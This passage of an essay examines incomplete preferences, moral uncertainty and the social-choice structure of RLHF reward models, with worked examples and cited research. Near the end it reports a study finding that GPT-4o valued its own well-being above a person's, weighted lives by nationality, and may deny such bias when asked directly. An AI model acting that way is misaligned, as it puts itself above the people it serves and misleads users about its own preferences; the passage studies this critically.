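The agent could refuse to leave Keep if it might later end up with something worse. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends a precautionary rule of this kind but shows that it fails in a longer series. Suppose the agent has A. A⁻ is slightly worse than A, A⁻⁻ is worse still, and B⁻ is slightly worse than B. Every version of A is unranked against every version of B. The agent will receive offers of A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻ in that order, and the series ends when it accepts one. It can work out what to do by starting from the end:

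1. At the last offer, it may take B⁻ or keep A.
2. At the third offer, the rule tells it to take B, because declining might leave it with B⁻.
3. At the second offer, it can therefore have A⁻⁻ by accepting or B by declining, and it may do either.
4. At the first offer, the rule tells it to take A⁻, because declining might leave it with A⁻⁻.

So it takes A⁻, although it could have kept A by declining everything. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps.

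Thornley (2023) proposes a different rule in *There are no coherence theorems*, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After leaving Keep for Expand, the agent would refuse Cancel. Thornley argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards from the end. Suppose the rule forced the agent to choose C over a better option B, because B is worse than an option A that it gave up earlier. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. But an agent that foresaw that giving up A would leave only B and C would have kept A.

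Gustafsson objects that Keep is no longer available when the agent chooses between Expand and Cancel, so caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost. This describes the rule fairly, but a designer has little apparent reason to mind if the rule prevents a pointless loss. A more important problem is that agents rarely know all their future offers. If Expand unexpectedly becomes impossible after the agent has spent the money, every remaining plan may be worse than Keep, and the rule then forbids them all.

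The agent could also switch only to options that are strictly better than what it has. A comment on *Why not subagents* attributes this rule to John Wentworth and points out that it avoids the trap but misses opportunities. If the agent can only get from A to something better by going through B, which it doesn't rank against A, it stays at A.

Or the agent could compare whole plans before it starts. "Expand, then cancel" is worse than keeping the original plan, so it would rule that plan out and follow any of the remaining ones. A discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* raises the question of whether such an agent still behaves as if some options were unranked. After choosing a plan, it acts as though it strictly prefers one option, even though it could have chosen another. If it permanently fixed its critical level, for example at 4, it would never fall into the trap, but it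 would be maximising a utility function again.

### Expected value across moral theories

An agent could also treat doubt about ethics like doubt about the weather. It gives each moral theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and chooses the option with the highest expected score across the theories.

Consider an agent with 90% credence in a theory that gives headaches no weight when a life is at stake. It has 10% credence in the plain sum, where a death is a billion times as bad as a headache. If saving a life is worth 1 on both theories, relieving N headaches has an expected value of

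$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

This is greater than 1 when N is above ten billion. The agent then relieves the headaches and lets the person die, although it is 90% confident that this is worse. With 1% credence in the plain sum, the threshold is a hundred billion. So any nonzero credence in the plain sum makes the agent aggregate fully, and the size of that credence only affects how many headaches are needed to outweigh the death.

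A defender of the other theory can object to scoring a life at 1. They might say that if no number of headaches can matter as much as a life, a life should count as infinitely valuable. But then a one-in-a-million credence in that theory would be enough to make us save the life every time, and the plain sum would never affect the choice. The result depends on how we put the theories on a common scale.

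*Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) illustrates the problem with two populations, one of four people with an average welfare of 50 and one of 16 people with an average of 25. Moving to the larger population raises total welfare by 200 and lowers the average by 25. With equal credence in the two formulas, the larger population has the higher expected value, by 87.5. But we could multiply every average by a million without changing how average welfare ranks anything, and then the smaller population would have the higher expected value. Ana's and Ben's scales raised the same difficulty.

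An agent can avoid these comparisons by following only the theory in which they have the most credence. In the headache case, the agent would save the life, because the theory that favours doing so has 90% of their credence. But suppose we divide that 90% equally among twelve versions of the theory that differ slightly in how they treat other harms. Each version gets 7.5%, so the agent would now follow the plain sum, which has 10%, although they are no more confident in it than before.

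### Greaves and Ord's result for large populations

Greaves and Ord show that the choice of scale stops mattering when populations are large enough, as long as the scale stays fixed. Suppose $n$ people have an average welfare of 100, and the agent can add one person at 50. Total welfare rises by 50, but the average falls by $50/(n+1)$. With 1% credence in the total and 99% in the average, the agent adds the person if more than 98 people already exist. If we multiply the averages by a million, the agent adds the person only if about 99 million exist. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for several other theories, including those that count only people who already exist. As the numbers grow, the total outweighs these rivals even if the agent has very little credence in it.

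Critical-level formulas are an exception, because their stakes also grow with every additional person. The agent acts on an average of the critical levels, weighted by its credences. With 40% credence in the total and 10% in a critical level of 10, it acts as if it held a single formula with a critical level of 2. If the average level is high enough, the agent will oppose adding large numbers of people with mediocre lives.

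Greaves and Ord also estimate how much this matters for preventing human extinction. They assume that:

- humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion new people per century;
- people alive now could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000;
- this would cost each of them 0.1% of their lifetime welfare.

The expected benefit is equivalent to saving 700 million lives, and the expected loss to losing seven million. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the view that counts only present people. An agent with even 2% credence in the total view and 98% in the other would make the sacrifice. This estimate assumes that a benefit to a present person scores equally on both views, and Greaves and Ord say that the result may not hold under other methods of comparison.

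The agent must also accept something close to the Repugnant Conclusion in practice, with lives just above its average critical level, however little credence it has in total and critical-level views. Greaves and Ord concede that one could reasonably take this as an argument against maximising expected value. They compare it to the case of a mugger who promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. You should refuse him even if you can't be certain that he is lying. But they think nobody should have less than about 1% credence in total and critical-level views, and we routinely insure our homes against risks that small. This makes the extinction case less like the mugging, but it is still odd that a larger number is enough to overcome a 90% credence in the headache case.

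*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* reaches a related conclusion without appealing to uncertainty. If the population unaffected by a choice is large enough, ranking outcomes by average welfare agrees with a critical-level formula. The critical level is the average welfare of the unaffected people, since adding someone above that level raises the average. If that average is high, the formula ranks adding some people as worse than not adding them, even though adding them would increase total welfare.

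### Giving each theory an equal say

Variance normalisation is meant to stop a theory from winning just because its numbers are larger. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across the options. Greaves and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this to giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, partly because that distance doesn't exist when scores have no limit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) cover the approach in *Moral Uncertainty* under the name "variance voting".

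With two options, the agent always follows the theory in which it has more credence, so it saves the life however many headaches there are. But a third option can change this. Suppose there are a hundred billion headaches, and the third option is to relieve them with a drug that kills 99 other people.

| Option | Theory that ignores headaches (90%) | Plain sum (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Save the person | 1 | 1 |
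| Relieve the headaches safely | 0 | 100 |
| Relieve them with the deadly drug | −99 | 1 |

The drug makes the scores in the middle column vary much more widely. After normalisation, saving the person beats safely relieving the headaches by only about 0.02 on the theory that ignores headaches, while relieving them wins by about 2.1 on the plain sum. Weighting by credence gives about 0.02 and 0.21, so the agent now lets the person die. Both theories rank the deadly drug below the safe treatment, yet making it available changes the agent's choice between the other two options. The designer could normalise over all possible options instead of those available, but Greaves and Ord note that the set of all possible options is hard to define.

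Another proposal is a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. If the delegates decide by majority, those who ignore headaches win every vote in our example, even on questions that hardly matter to them. Letting delegates trade votes would give the minority some influence, but the designer would then need rules for bargaining. Eckersley objects that a parliament still has to decide how much one theory's concerns are worth in terms of another's, and doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. For example, if each of the three orderings in the table of probabilities has a third of the delegates, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, all by two to one, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

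*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets the people affected rank moral theories, and a higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower one. In its main example, utilitarianism favours stealing insulin, while an absolute prohibition favours waiting. Ranking the theories avoids the need for an exchange rate between them, but if people rank the two equally, the agent needs another way to choose.

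Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight of a theory should depend on the situation. For example, judging acts by their consequences is less reliable when the consequences are hard to predict. They show that weighting theories this way can violate weak Pareto, which here means that an option is better if every theory ranks it higher. Suppose a theory about consequences scores two options at 10 and 9, and a theory about duties scores them at 4 and 3. Both theories favour the first option. But if its consequences are hard to predict, the agent might give consequences a weight of 0.1 and duties 0.9, for a score of 4.6. If the second option is predictable and the weights are reversed, it scores 8.4 and wins. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Using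 the same weights for every option in a choice would prevent the reversal, but then the agent couldn't account for differences in how predictable the options are.

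## Learning a utility function from people's judgments

Developers of language models usually collect people's judgments about pairs of responses and fit a scoring function to them, rather than writing down a formula for welfare. This doesn't leave the ethical choices entirely to the public, because people disagree and the fitting has to turn their conflicting answers into one score per response. A score learned this way still ranks everything, so, as Eckersley noted, it doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. It also determines how much one person's large stake counts against many people's small ones, often without anyone having decided this.

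### Fitting a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe step by step. People see a prompt with two responses and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, on the assumption that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

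This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, people are expected to choose each of two responses half the time if the scores are the same, and to choose one 73% of the time if it scores 1 higher. Developers pick the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

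Suppose 60 people each gain 1 from response A and nothing from response B, while the other 40 each gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The total gain is 400 from B and 60 from A. But if everyone correctly picks the response that benefits them more, 60% choose A. The fitted model reproduces this share by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

People make mistakes, especially when they have little at stake. Suppose each person's answers follow the same logistic curve in their own gain. Those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who gain 10 from B almost always choose B. A then gets about 43.9% of the answers, and the fitted utility of B is about 0.25 higher than that of A.

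So the errors contain information about how much people care, but the model favours B only if people make enough of them. If the 60 were slightly more careful and chose A more than five times in six, A would win again, even though everyone's welfare would be unchanged.

The curve also flattens, so the result would hardly change if the 40 people stood to gain a million instead of 10, because they already choose B nearly every time. Suppose one person is dying, N people have headaches, and we ask all of them whom to help. The dying person always chooses to be saved. If each person with a headache chooses relief 50.25% of the time, most answers favor relief once N is above 200, however bad death is. If nobody makes mistakes, two headaches are enough. This procedure limits how much one large harm can count, whereas someone who accepts partial aggregation wants to limit how much small harms can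 add up to.

Raters could also judge on behalf of others rather than selfishly. Most would then probably save the life, as most survey respondents did, and the fitted model would rank that option higher too. It would reproduce the majority's moral view, whether or not that view is right.

### A hidden voting rule

With more than two responses, the fitting amounts to a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This is because, when the scores fit as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win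 rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the observed rates. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

Suppose we add a third response, C, which everyone regards as a slightly worse version of B, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
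| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nothing has changed for anyone who gets A or B. The sum also favours B, but only by coincidence, because a slightly worse version of A would have helped A instead. This could easily happen in practice, since language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, propose giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, which requires defining how similar two responses must be to count as close.

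Many developers first replace the answers about each pair with the majority's choice, to remove what they regard as noise. According to the survey, the fitted model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority. In the table, A beats both B and C, so it comes first again.

A real reward model also can't set each score freely, because it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that a learned reward model that is linear in those features can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. This violates unanimity, one of the least controversial conditions in the subject.

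Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for poorer students. Training the chatbot on users' preferences makes it mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very bad for the few who can't afford college without help. If the developers had asked for ratings of how useful each response was and fitted an ordinary regression to them, they would have estimated average utility, which favours mentioning the grant.

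Comparisons sometimes rank responses in the same order as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response, with no link between one response and another. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the response that helps a few people enormously also bores the rest. They also prove that no method based only on comparisons, even error-free ones, can always recover the order of average utilities. But they don't recommend average utility in every case, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

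They suggest fitting a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that developers can see where raters disagree. In their test, half the comparisons favoured the more helpful response and the other half the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Penalising responses with widely spread scores reduced this to 13.4%, but made the model about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The penalty works well when disagreement is a sign of danger, but users also disagree about the Pell Grant, so it could make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grant.

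Borda counts also give people a reason to lie about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one person drawn at random decides. In the case of the 60 and the 40, A would win 60% of the time, no matter how much the 40 had at stake.

### How much average welfare the training can lose

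Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far these methods can fall short of the best average utility. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people's answers follow the logistic curve with steepness β, so that someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 with probability σ(β). A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person answers only one question and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

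$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof uses a population in which a few people have a lot at stake and everyone else has very little. With β at 10, for example, suppose about 4.8% of people gain 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the remaining 95.2% gain 0.01 from every response except the special one. The larger group answers almost at random, but its slight preference against the special response exactly offsets the smaller group's strong preference for it. Every pair of responses therefore splits the population in half. The developer can't tell which response is special, even though that response has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other.

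| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable answers make the worst case worse, because fewer errors reveal less about how much people care.

A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average in comparisons, rather than fitting a score to each response. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each of the three some of the time, whereas a reward model's scores cannot match all three preferences.

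When Gölz and colleagues included the penalty for moving away from the original model, they found that RLHF's distortion could grow exponentially with β. In their example, raters mostly judge a response that the original model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for that response but wrong for the two that the model does give. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since shown that this mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the model gives causes the exponential loss. When the compared responses come from the same distribution as the original model's, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards stays within a constant factor of the best possible result. The exponential growth therefore depends mainly on how developers collect their data.

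These results all use average utility as the standard, which someone who rejects full aggregation wouldn't accept. But in the worst case above, the response with the highest average is also the one that helps the people with the most at stake, so failing to choose it is a mistake on either view.

Part of the conflict disappears if different users can get different responses. Suppose half of all users gain 1 from A and nothing from B, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the same response, or the same mixture of responses, produces an average gain of 0.5, but giving each half its favourite produces an average of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses what a system knows about its users to train one policy that tailors responses in this way. Given enough data, for every group on a list, including groups that overlap,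 the policy's distortion relative to the best single mixture for that group is at most the limit in the table. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But an agent with a single dose of medicine still has to decide who gets it.

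### Training for the worst-served group

Some researchers replace the average with maximin. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups and fit a separate reward model to each. They then train the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards, again with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also argues that the averaging itself puts minorities at a disadvantage, so corrections after training leave the cause in place.

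The method protects only groups, so a very badly served person in a well-served group gets no special attention. It also requires comparing levels of welfare between groups, and these levels can't be inferred from comparisons of responses. If we add 5 to all of one group's scores, the model predicts the same answers from that group, but a different group may count as the worst off. Developers have to fix a common zero in some other way, as with the Nash product.

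Training for the worst-served group can also work poorly when that group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment with film reviews in which most raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. This training brought the minority close to parity only when it made up at least about 20% of the raters. Below that, there was too little data to estimate what the minority wanted. Their own method uses everyone's answers to learn the traits that groups share, and each group's data only to learn the differences. It won up to 20% more often in head-to-head comparisons with the earlier method. A rule that gives the worst-off priority therefore needs good information about them, and they may be the people developers hear from least.

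One comparison per person isn't enough for most egalitarian formulas. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first response. If each person answers a single question, a population split evenly between strong opposing preferences looks the same as one in which nobody cares. With two questions per person, and some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, developers can work out how many people of each type there are. They could then apply any social welfare function they liked, which seems worth the extra question.

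### Maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities

Based on Harsanyi's theorem, developers could combine people's preferences by estimating each person's utilities and having the AI system maximise a weighted sum of them. This would be more open, because anyone could see the weights and dispute them.

But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and fitted scores are a poor way to choose them. Suppose Ana chooses her favourite response 95% of the time and Ben chooses his 75% of the time. Scores fitted separately to their answers put Ana's favourite 2.9 above the alternative and Ben's only 1.1 above it. The difference may arise because Ana has more at stake, or because Ben was tired. Adding up these scores would give careful raters more influence than careless ones.

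Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aiming AI systems at people's combined preferences. They argue that people's stated preferences may not match their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that preferences change over time and with the context. Some of a person's values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale. If so, a utility function can't represent even one person's values, and Harsanyi's first premise is false. Raters also often answer a narrower question, such as which response is less harmful, but their answer is treated as an overall preference in training.

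They also object to combining everyone's preferences into a single goal. They argue that finding the best outcome for all those preferences at once is computationally intractable, that people have an incentive to misreport what they want, and that a single goal doesn't suit people's varied uses for AI or their differing interests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each system follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. They suggest asking people for principles in a contractualist, egalitarian or prioritarian spirit. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim their arguments are decisive.

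The objections about preferences seem right to me, and they count against treating a reward score as a measure of welfare. They are weaker against a weighted sum based on better measurements, such as quality-adjusted life years. The proposal to agree on standards has an advantage, because people who can't agree on a general theory may still agree on how a hospital's triage software should work. But that software may have to choose between a few serious cases and many mild ones, and the people who negotiate its standards will then disagree in the same ways as the survey respondents did. Contractualism has particular trouble with how much the number of people affected should matter, as Scanlon acknowledged.

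Writing the principles into a "constitution" and training a model to follow it doesn't remove the difficulty either. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views, this time about the principles, and then decide what to do when the principles conflict.

### Trade-offs measured in language models

Whatever developers intend, we can examine the trade-offs that a trained model makes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then fitted a utility to each outcome in the form of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,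 the predicted chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right).$$

Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three sampled outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

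To measure trade-offs, they asked about different quantities N of the same good and fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

Comparing these curves gives an exchange rate between goods. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. Its choices also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a second test, which measured well-being in quality-adjusted life years, its choices ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. Few people would defend such weights, which can arise without any developer choosing them.

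The ten-to-one exchange rate holds at every scale only if both curves have the same slope $a$. If the slope for Japanese lives were a fifth lower than for American ones, and one Japanese life were worth ten American ones, a thousand Japanese lives would be worth about 2,500 American ones rather than 10,000.

The shape of the curve also matters for small harms. Taken literally, a logarithm with a positive slope implies full aggregation, because it has no ceiling. But the researchers chose the curve and could check its fit only for the quantities they asked about. A curve with a ceiling might fit the same answers about as well and imply the opposite. The experiments compared lives with lives and life years with life years, so they don't show whether any of these models would rank relieving enough headaches above saving a life.

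A logarithmic utility function also implies a strange attitude to risk. Saving 100 people for certain has the same expected utility as a 50-50 gamble between saving one person and saving 10,000, because ln 100 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 10,000. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility. A model that did this with a logarithmic utility for lives saved would choose to save 100 people for certain over a 50-50 gamble between saving one and saving 9,000, even though the gamble saves about 4,500 on average.

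The numbers warrant caution for three more reasons. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state is better, so a model may respond to what an option suggests about the rest of the world as well as to the lives it mentions. The model also can't answer that two options are equal or that it can't rank them. If it chooses each of them half the time, the fitting treats them as tied, even if the model can't rank them. Finally, GPT-4o is old by now, so its exchange rates are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026.

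Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained the model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it wasn't trained on. Developers could try the same with trade-offs between lives, but assembly members will disagree about those, and somebody has to choose the rule for combining their answers.
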